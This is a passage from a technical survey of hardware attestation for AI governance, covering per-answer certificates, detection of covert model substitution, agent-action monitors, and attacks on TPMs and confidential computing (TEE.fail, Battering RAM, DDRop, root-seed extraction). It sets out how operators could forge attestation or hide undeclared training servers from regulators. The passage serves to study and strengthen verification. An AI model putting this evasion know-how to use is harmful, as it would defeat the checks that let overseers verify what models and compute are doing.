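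In *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026), the software that records an agent's actions also controls them. The system runs the agent in an Intel TDX virtual machine with an H100. For each request, it lists the expected tool calls and permitted system calls. A monitor checks every action against this list before allowing it, and records the action and the decision. The agent can't act without going through the monitor, so the record doesn't depend on the agent reporting its own actions. The attestations added less than 1 per cent to running time. However, a language model judges whether actions comply with regulations, and attestation can show that it gave a verdict but not that the verdict was right.

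### A hash of each answer in a TPM quote

Vinjam and Narukulla (2025), in *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, propose a certificate for every answer from a model running on a personal or office computer. The certificate contains a record such as

record = time || H(query) || H(response) || H(model manifest) || device || software version

The computer submits the record, or in practice its hash, as the requester's data for a TPM quote. A verifier then makes five checks:

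1. The endorsement key's certificate leads back to the TPM's manufacturer.
2. The attestation key's signature on the quote is valid.
3. The PCR values match an approved system image.
4. The model manifest's hash matches the one the model's developer published.
5. The hash of the response matches the one in the record.

The TPM signs whatever bytes it receives, so passing all five checks does not establish "hardware-rooted provenance", contrary to Vinjam and Narukulla's conclusion. An operator could have a cheap model write the answer, hash that answer, copy the expensive model's manifest hash from the developer's website and request a TPM quote. The result would pass every check. The TPM is genuine, the signature is valid, and the PCRs are correct because the computer started the approved system. The manifest hash matches because the operator copied it, and the response hash matches because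 the operator hashed the cheap model's answer.

The missing step is evidence that the approved system submits only real outputs. For this, it would need four properties:

- It hashes the weights that it loads, instead of accepting a hash from someone else.
- It builds the record from the prompt it received and the answer it generated.
- No other program can use the attestation key.
- Administrators can't log in and change any of this.

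If a reviewer has confirmed these properties for the image identified by the PCRs, the quote supports the output claim.

The scheme has two smaller gaps. None of the five checks establishes that the attestation key and the endorsement key are in the same TPM, so the verifier also has to enrol the attestation key. The record contains the computer's own clock reading but no nonce, so an operator could create a certificate in June for an answer supposedly given in March.

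### The Trusted Model Environment

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, put the hashing inside a TDX virtual machine connected to a confidential H100. Their main aim is to let several parties question a model about private documents, but their attestations also support the output claim:

A_model = Sign(H(weights), nonce)

A_input = Sign(H(input), nonce)

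A_output = Sign(H(system prompt, A_input, A_model, answer), nonce)

The third statement includes the first two, so a change to the weights, the input, the system prompt or the answer would invalidate it. The hash of the weights also covers the adapter.

The host can't alter the software that computes the hashes, but the processor signs whatever that software submits, just as a TPM does. The auditor therefore has to review the software and confirm that the firm's administrators can't get in. Duddu and He exclude side channels from their threat model. Their design also doesn't monitor memory writes as EVOLVE does, so it wouldn't detect an attacker who exploited a bug in the serving program to overwrite an answer. The signed items don't include sampling settings, so the reviewed software has to keep those settings fixed.

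Hashing a model's 7 to 9 billion weights took about a minute, but the system does this only once, at start-up. The recurring hardware attestation added less than 0.2 per cent to the time taken, partly because the baseline includes the 8.6 seconds a second model takes to check each answer for leaked secrets. In one application, hashing and attestation took about 20 milliseconds for a request shared by two parties, which would be about 1 per cent of an ordinary two-second answer. In PAL\*M's tests, by contrast, a single attested answer took three times as long as an ordinary one.

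Two methods reduce the overhead further. The virtual machine can generate a signing key, have the processor attest it once, and sign every later answer with it. It can also arrange the hashes of many answers in a tree and have the processor sign only the root. In a batch of 1,024 answers, each customer would need ten other hashes from the tree to check their answer.

The attested input must be the one the customer sent. Otherwise, a provider could have a cheap model write an answer and then ask the expensive model to repeat it word for word. A certificate that covered only the model and the answer would be accurate but misleading. If it also contained a hash of the full input, including the system prompt, the customer could detect the trick.

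Preparing the input can also hide changes. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes attested records for a funding agency that uses a language model to help score applications. Each record contains hashes of both the file the applicant submitted and the cleaned-up text the model read. The cleaning takes place outside the protected environment, so an auditor would have to repeat it to check that no favourable paragraph was removed. Bicakci also stresses that attestation can show that the declared model and scoring rules were used, but not that the model made a good decision.

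### A request sent to a cheaper model

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines *model substitution* as a provider covertly using a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. One of its examples is replacing Llama-3.1-405B with Llama-3.1-70B. At two bytes per weight, this reduces the memory needed from 810 to 140 gigabytes.

Suppose a customer pays for model M, which passed its safety test and is loaded on an attested server. When demand is high, the provider's routing software sends the customer's request to a cheaper model, M′. The claims that M passed its test and is loaded on the server remain true, so the customer needs separate evidence of which model produced this particular answer.

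In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the customer encrypts the prompt to a key held inside an enclave that has committed to M. The router can't read the prompt and so can't pass it to M′. If the provider offers an enclave running M′ instead, the customer sees the wrong hash in that enclave's report before sending anything. The Trusted Model Environment also uses encrypted channels, and its signed statement identifies the model.

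*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) does not use trusted hardware. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, hidden prompts and sampling rules. After each answer, it produces a proof about randomly chosen pieces of the computation. If half of the pieces are wrong, the chance that 105 checks all miss them is 2^-105. Even a provider that tried 2^64 times would have only about a 2^-41 chance of passing. Sending the whole request to M′ makes every piece wrong, so any check would catch it.

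By default, however, the system tolerates errors in just under half of the computation or of the answer's tokens. Lowering that limit to a tenth would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation. One proof with 153 checks took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion weights, so the system is not yet practical for proving every answer from a large model. Song also has yet to prove that the tested version keeps the weights secret.

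Without the provider's cooperation, an auditor can look for statistical evidence in the answers. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, run the advertised model on each returned text and measure how surprising the text is to that model:

z = (observed surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

Honest providers use different sampling settings, so the method first finds the temperature (a setting that controls randomness) that brings the average z closest to zero. It then counts the answers with z above 3 and flags the provider if there are more than an honest provider's settings would produce.

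Mei and colleagues simulated a provider that substituted 10 per cent of 200 requests, using real answers from six substitute models. Across 16 combinations of model and request type, the median chance of detection was 99 per cent. But for long answers from the previous release of the same model, served by its developer, the chance of detection was zero. Across 26 ordinary providers, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent. A provider that used the right model but added its own system prompt was flagged in 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent with longer ones. The method requires the advertised model's weights, so the firm would have to share its fine-tuned model with the auditor.

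| Evidence | Does it reveal the rerouted request? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attested test score | No | It covers only the test |
| Attested loading of M | No | M can stay loaded while M′ answers |
| Sokolov's agent record | Only if measured software records the model actually used | The operator could supply M's digest |
| Vinjam and Narukulla's certificate | Only if measured software creates the record | The operator could copy M's manifest hash |
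| Schnabl and colleagues' serving enclave | Yes | Only an enclave committed to M can read the prompt |
| Trusted Model Environment | Yes | The signed statement links the answer to M |
| FlashProve-Next | Yes | The computation does not match the commitment to M |
| API-TAIL | No | It detects patterns across many requests |

A "yes" holds only if the customer's software rejects every response that lacks valid evidence. If it accepts responses without a certificate when the server is busy, the provider can use M′ to produce those responses.

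## When the operator of the hardware is the party being checked

In the cases discussed so far, the firm being audited has usually rented its server, so the cloud provider could confirm which TPM was in the machine and keep the firm's staff away from the motherboard. A firm that buys its own servers has no cloud provider to do this. If a regulator asks what it trained, the firm itself owns the machines, the building and the maintenance records. Under a treaty between states, the owner could be a government with its own chip laboratory.

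Engineers designed the TPM mainly for owners who want to know the true state of their machines. A bank that attests its own servers, for example, wants to detect malware and gains nothing by fooling the check. A firm hiding a training run has a reason to falsify the attestation, and it can open the server case at any time. Certified TPM chips resist some physical attacks, but the certification doesn't cover the wiring around the chip.

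Published attacks differ in the access they need and the guarantee they break. Some expose a signing key, which lets the attacker sign any record. Others produce a genuine signature on a false record without exposing the key. Vendors usually treat an attack as less serious if it requires opening the case. That makes little difference to a regulator, because the owner already has every kind of access. It matters more whether a fix exists and whether the auditor can tell that a machine has it.

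### Attacks on TPMs

In TPM-FAIL (2019), one of the best-known attacks on TPMs, Moghimi and colleagues found that the time Intel's firmware TPM and an STMicroelectronics chip took to make elliptic-curve signatures varied slightly with a secret number. From enough timings, they could calculate the private key, which took 4 to 20 minutes on the Intel TPM. They also recovered a VPN server's key over a fast network in about five hours. The STMicroelectronics chip had a Common Criteria certificate.

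In faulTPM (2023), Jacob and colleagues spent two to three hours with the machine and extracted the secrets of firmware TPMs inside AMD processors by briefly disturbing the processors' voltage. Shen and Qin note in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) that similar faults had already exposed the secrets behind AMD's attestation reports on processors from Zen 1 to Zen 3.

The other attacks exploited mistakes in design or code. In 2018, Han and colleagues showed that some computers mishandled the TPM's state during sleep, so an administrator could reset the PCRs and fill them with the hashes of a clean start-up. In 2023, Quarkslab found two places where the Trusted Computing Group's reference code read or wrote just past the end of a buffer. The table also includes the 2026 flaw that lets an affected TPM activate a key it doesn't hold.

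| Attack | Access needed | Affected products | Guarantee broken | Response and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep resets, 2018 | Administrator rights | PCs from several makers | Accuracy of the boot record | Firmware updates from PC makers |
| TPM-FAIL, 2019 | Software on the machine, or a fast network | Intel firmware TPM, one STMicroelectronics chip | Secrecy of elliptic-curve signing keys | Both companies prepared fixes |
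| Buffer errors, 2023 | Ability to send TPM commands | TPMs built on the reference code | Possibly the secrecy of keys | Corrected code and vendor updates |
| faulTPM, 2023 | Hours with the open machine | AMD firmware TPMs, Zen 2 and Zen 3 | Secrecy of everything in the TPM | AMD called such attacks typically out of scope and announced no fix for chips already sold |
| Key activation flaw, 2026 | Administrator rights | TPMs built on reference code up to version 184 | Proof that a signing key is in the TPM | Corrected code, but many vendors' status was unknown in August |

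Most of these attacks are no longer a serious problem for an auditor who insists on recent firmware. The exception is faulTPM, so an auditor who suspects the owner should not accept a firmware TPM on the affected AMD processors.

### Attacks on the memory bus

A confidential virtual machine's encrypted data still travels along wires between the processor and the memory modules, and an attacker can put a small circuit board, called an *interposer*, between a module and its socket.

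Two groups published such attacks on servers with DDR4 memory in autumn 2025. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only monitored traffic on the memory bus. Battering RAM redirected reads and writes to locations the attacker controlled, using a board that cost less than 50 euros according to KU Leuven, where part of the team works. Keysight (2025) puts the cost of the two groups' interposers at $50 to $1,000. The Hacker News (2025) lists Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP among the technologies Battering RAM compromised. Intel (2025) acknowledges that attackers could use either method against SGX attestation keys.

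In October 2025, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the listening attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Its equipment cost less than $1,000 in second-hand parts, while earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attacker also has to control the operating system kernel, which the owner of the hardware can do. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack.

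The weakness is that the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes. If a program writes three values to one address and they appear on the bus as A7, 3C and A7, the listener can't decrypt them but knows that the first and third are the same. Chuang and colleagues used such repeats on a machine whose official security status was "UpToDate" to recover the key that identifies a genuine Intel processor. With that key, they could sign TDX reports for virtual machines that had no protection.

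Chuang and colleagues had a narrower result on AMD. They extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine on a Zen 5 processor, but not the key that signs AMD's attestation reports. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software, but that feature doesn't hide the signals on the memory bus.

Intel and AMD have both said that they do not promise protection against these attacks. Intel did not plan to issue a vulnerability number for WireTap or Battering RAM, and it keeps the same position in its *TEE.fail* (2025) notice, which covers 4th and 5th Generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it does not plan any mitigations. Intel offers a memory integrity mode on its newer processors that helps against redirection, as in Battering RAM,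 but it would not stop an attacker who only observes memory traffic. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a microcode update cannot change the encryption engine in existing processors.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the next attack, which was cheaper and harder to notice. It uses an interposer that drops selected writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. The old data still decrypts correctly, and the processor cannot check whether it is current. Unlike the TEE.fail equipment, the interposer works at DDR5's full speed, and an attacker can install it in minutes. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* gives its cost as less than $200. The attack interferes with protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD processors, and on TDX it can also forge attestation reports.

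The companies' position is reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the provider's physical security, but it means that neither company promises the protection a regulator needs.

### Attacks that leave the case closed

Several attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP have also needed only software. In January 2026, researchers disclosed StackWarp, which lets a malicious host run its own code inside a protected virtual machine on Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors. The attestation report can then be genuine even though the program it describes no longer controls the virtual machine. AMD rated the flaw low severity and told SecurityWeek that patches for its server processors had been available since July 2025.

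Other attacks forge the report itself. Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked, which ETH Zurich researchers disclosed in April, worked every time in tests. It misdirected memory traffic inside the processor during start-up. Researchers on the same project later found a second way to do this, which XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes. A malicious host can use this method to read and change a virtual machine's memory or forge its report. Mior became public in November with Skyfall, which exposes data but does not forge reports.

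The most damaging result for old evidence concerns EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD server processors with SEV-SNP. AMD ties each chip's signing key to its firmware version through a chain of hashes. In simplified form, the chain starts from a secret root seed s_255, and

s_(i−1) = H(s_i)

Firmware with security version 7 receives s_7. It can calculate s_6 from that, but not s_8, so a flaw in version 7 should not let anyone sign as version 8. Shen and Qin extracted s_255 using only software. Anyone with that seed can calculate the whole chain and sign a report for any firmware version, including versions AMD hasn't released yet.

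AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action, because the attack first requires a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. This is unconvincing because the earlier flaw is in code that AMD can't change after manufacture, and an owner can reinstall the old firmware that exploits it. AMD argued that a verifier would see the old version in the report, but the extracted seed defeats that defence. Shen and Qin tested one Milan model and did not show that later generations have the same problem. Until AMD offers a better answer, a regulator should not rely on Milan processors that the suspected party controls.

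| Attack | Access needed | Affected technology | Guarantee broken | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Brief physical access | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Secrecy and integrity of memory, SGX attestation | Out of scope for Intel, whose newer processors offer an integrity mode |
| WireTap, 2025 | Physical access | SGX with DDR4 | Secrecy of memory, SGX attestation | Out of scope for Intel |
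| TEE.fail, 2025 | Physical access and control of the kernel | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Secrecy of memory, Intel attestation | No fix planned by AMD, none possible in microcode for current Intel processors |
| StackWarp, 2026 | Control of the host | SEV-SNP, Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Integrity of the running program | Patched |
| Root seed extraction, 2026 | Control of the host and its firmware | SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan | Attestation for every firmware version | AMD saw no need for action |
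| Mior, 2026 | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS | SEV-SNP | Secrecy and integrity of memory, attestation | AMD firmware dated 12 August, with platform firmware planned for December |
| Skyfall, 2026 | Control of the hypervisor | SEV-SNP | Secrecy of memory | AMD microcode dated 12 August, with platform firmware planned for November |

### What happens to the GPU evidence

TEE.fail defeated NVIDIA's attestation without exposing any NVIDIA key. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own and passed the check while running work without protection.

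The auditor relies on the CPU report to show which GPUs did the work and which software controlled them. A firm that can forge this report can list eight GPUs that it borrowed for a minute and train on eight others. Even if the listed GPUs do the training, the firm's software holds the session keys and can send those GPUs any program.

The auditor would still know that genuine GPUs with approved firmware had answered a fresh challenge. That helps somewhat with counting chips but provides almost no evidence about a training run. Chantasantitam and colleagues explicitly exclude memory-bus devices and swapped GPUs from the threats their PAL\*M system addresses. An auditor can therefore benefit from its low overhead only if they trust whoever physically controls the server.

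### Revocation and updates

When a key leaks, the chip maker can revoke its certificate so that verifiers reject it. But someone has to discover the leak first, and a firm that extracted the key from its own server will not report it. Without revocation, the certificate of an "UpToDate" machine would keep passing every check.

If the auditor learns in 2028 that a processor's key leaked at some unknown time, every report signed with that key becomes doubtful. An independent archive can show that a report existed in 2026, but not that the key was still secret then.

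Firmware updates work well against the software attacks because the auditor can refuse reports from older versions, but their timing is a problem. AMD's firmware against Mior is dated August, the attack became public in November, and AMD planned to give server makers the full platform firmware only in December. An auditor who accepted a report in September had no public reason to reject it. An owner under suspicion may also have a motive to update late. The auditor should therefore set a deadline for each update and reconsider earlier evidence whenever a new flaw appears.

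Neither reply works against an attack on the memory bus, because there is no repaired version to demand.

### Seals, inspections and lists of known processors

If software can't stop the owner from opening the case, the auditor can still try to detect whether someone has opened it. Ansari argues that detection is the right standard for governance hardware. A device need not withstand every attack as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later, much as nuclear inspectors rely on seals and records.

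Inspecting a sample of servers is much more useful if the auditor also keeps a list of the processors that may sign evidence. Without a list, a firm with 1,000 declared servers could tamper with just one and use its leaked key to sign false reports for all of them. An inspector who opens 50 servers at random has a 5 per cent chance of choosing the one that was tampered with.

With a list, each server must present its own processor's certificate, so a firm that wants to lie about 50 servers needs the keys of 50 processors. The same random inspection would include at least one of those processors 93 per cent of the time. Intel similarly suggests that platform owners can use certificates to show which machines they control. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are already adopting lists of approved processors or checks on a machine's location.

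The inspector still has to recognise the tampering. An attacker can remove an interposer once it has copied the key, leaving a server that looks normal but has a compromised identity. The servers therefore need seals from the day they enter service. Seals also have to allow for repairs. If 5 per cent of 1,000 servers need new memory in a year, the inspectors will find 50 seals broken for innocent reasons, unless somebody independent attends each repair.

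Better enclosures could erase their keys when opened. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) propose a sealed module that would hold a model's weights and do all the computation on them. They warn that FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, was not written with state attackers explicitly in mind. They cite an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop sufficient tamper resistance. The complete module is probably several years from production.

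Location checks help only if the location is trustworthy. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) concerns evidence that ties a confidential virtual machine to a data centre. Such evidence is valuable to a customer who trusts a large cloud provider and fears that the machine is running outside its data centres, but it doesn't help a regulator who suspects the data centre's owner. The regulator also can't assume that an encrypted connection ends at the machine that supplied the evidence. *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (SC Media, 2026) reports research that found relay attacks against all seven tested ways of binding the two.

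### Several roots of trust

An auditor can also require separate evidence from the server's TPM, its CPU and its GPUs. TEE.fail doesn't reveal the key of a separate TPM chip, so the firm would need another method to forge the TPM's quote.

How much this helps depends on how independent the components are. If the firm had a 10 per cent chance of defeating the TPM and the same chance of defeating the CPU, its chance of defeating both would be 1 per cent if the two were independent. But one technician with an open server can work on both, and the firm may not need the TPM's key, because it can feed false measurements over the bus to a TPM on a separate chip. The chance of defeating both could therefore be anywhere up to 10 per cent.

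The roots of trust also need different makers. TDX and SGX depend on the same Intel component for attestation, so requiring evidence from both would add little. For a treaty, the makers' nationality matters too, because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies and another state might reasonably ask whether the US government could compel one of them to certify a false key. Ansari considers a supply chain compromise the more serious threat from states, since altering chips one by one is slow but a flaw inserted during design or production could affect every chip.

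A zero-knowledge proof of training would not depend on any of these manufacturers, but it remains far too slow for large models.

### One thousand declared servers and fifty undeclared ones

Even if every defence works, the evidence covers only the servers a firm has declared. A firm could declare 1,000 servers with eight GPUs each, run no forbidden jobs on them, and return complete, honest evidence from all of them for 30 days, while keeping 50 undeclared servers in another building.

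The evidence supports this claim:

*No declared server ran a forbidden job.*

The regulator wants a different one:

*The firm did not run a forbidden job.*

The second claim follows from the first only if the declared servers are the only ones the firm used. No quote can show that, because an undeclared server doesn't have to answer any challenge. Randomly inspecting the declared servers doesn't help either, because inspectors could open all 1,000 and still have no chance of finding the other 50.

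The fifty undeclared servers contain 400 GPUs. If each GPU sustains 10^15 operations per second, a plausible rate for a recent model, together they perform 4 × 10^17 per second. Ansari cites an estimate that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation used for pretraining. For a model pretrained with 10^25 operations, that is less than 10^23, which the undeclared servers could complete in under three days. Repeating the pretraining would take them about 290 days.

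Gaps in time have the same effect as missing machines. The declared servers provide 720,000 server-hours in 30 days. If the evidence covers 97 per cent of those hours, the remaining 21,600 are equivalent to 30 servers running unsupervised all month. An auditor should therefore ask for an account of every hour, including repairs and idle time.

Finding the undeclared servers requires evidence from outside them. A registry of chip sales might show that the firm bought 8,400 GPUs but declared only 8,000. Such a registry is probably the best lead, and Ansari notes that it is practical to enforce because few factories make advanced chips. It would miss smuggled chips and those that another company bought on the firm's behalf.

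Electricity records could help too. At about 14 kilowatts per server, the hidden machines would draw 700 kilowatts, compared with 14 megawatts for the declared ones. If they were in the same building, they would add 5 per cent to its server load, an increase that cooling or a busy month might explain. Their power use in a separate building would look like that of many other small data centres. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring raises false alarms.

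The firm could rent servers instead of owning hidden ones. Cloud providers can check their customers' identities and look for signs of AI training in power and network use. Classifiers have identified training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but only when nobody was trying to deceive them. A customer can also divide the work among several providers so that none of them sees a large job. Ansari cites a calculation that training BLOOM, a 2022 language model, could in theory be split into 58 jobs of 10^22 operations each.

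### What is feasible now

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates 20 ways of governing AI hardware by how close they are to use. The ratings show a mismatch in the example between attestation, which concerns the declared servers, and the measures that could reveal the other 50, most of which are administrative.

| Measure | Ansari's rating | Could it reveal the 50 undeclared servers? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Deployable now | Only if inspectors know where to look |
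| Power monitoring | Deployable now for coarse detection | Possibly, with other evidence |
| Cloud providers' usage records | Deployable now | Only if the firm rented them |
| Registry of chips | Near-term | Yes, if it includes every sale |
| Remote attestation built on commercial hardware | Near-term | No |
| Attested workloads, to the standard governance needs | Requires research | No |
| Meters inside the chip that count operations | Requires research | Only if hidden chips must report to keep working |

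Ansari expects that the chip-level mechanisms most needed for a treaty will take six to eight years or more, including four years for enough new chips to come into use. Multi-GPU support removes one reason for giving attested workloads a low rating, but the attacks on the memory bus are a good reason to keep the rating low.

Those attacks also weaken one of Ansari's arguments. The taxonomy divides adversaries into commercial firms, well-resourced groups outside government, and states. It assumes that commercial firms will mostly attack software, and that physical attacks do not scale because somebody has to work on each chip. But an interposer for less than $200 puts a physical attack within any firm's budget, and where verifiers accept any genuine processor, a single leaked key is enough to forge evidence for many machines. If verifiers instead check against the list of known processors,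 a firm must attack more chips to forge evidence for more machines.

The July 2026 agenda by Gekker and colleagues draws on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, who ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among priorities for AI security. The agenda recommends building on hardware that is already available. It also lists gaps, including the lack of a common attestation format for different makers' chips and the lack of monitoring tools that work inside protected environments. The paper discloses that several authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations.

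The agenda is mainly about preventing the theft of a company's model. In that setting the company wants the protection to work, so confidential computing can be useful despite known physical weaknesses. However, Gekker and colleagues write that existing protected environments were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. Their auditing proposals are more relevant to checking the company itself. They point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps at least two resident inspectors at each operating reactor site. Resident inspectors at a large data centre could attend repairs, check seals and compare deliveries with the list of declared machines, none of which requires new chips.

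### What the law requires

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The model's developer must then assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents. The Act does not require the developer to supply a TPM quote or any other signed evidence from hardware.

In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The United Kingdom relies on voluntary testing agreements. Ansari concludes that all three approaches depended on figures that developers reported themselves, and that none established an independent technical way to check them. US export controls restrict who may buy advanced chips but do not by themselves provide a way to verify what happens to a chip after the sale.

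At the rate assumed above, the running example's 72 hours on eight GPUs comes to about 2 × 10^21 operations, roughly a five-thousandth of the European threshold of 10^25. Ansari advises legislators to fund research before writing rules that assume immature mechanisms work, and to start on registries and identity checks in the meantime. For now, a firm is more likely to need attestation because of a contract than a statute. Gekker and colleagues report that some customers have begun to require confidential computing before they will buy.
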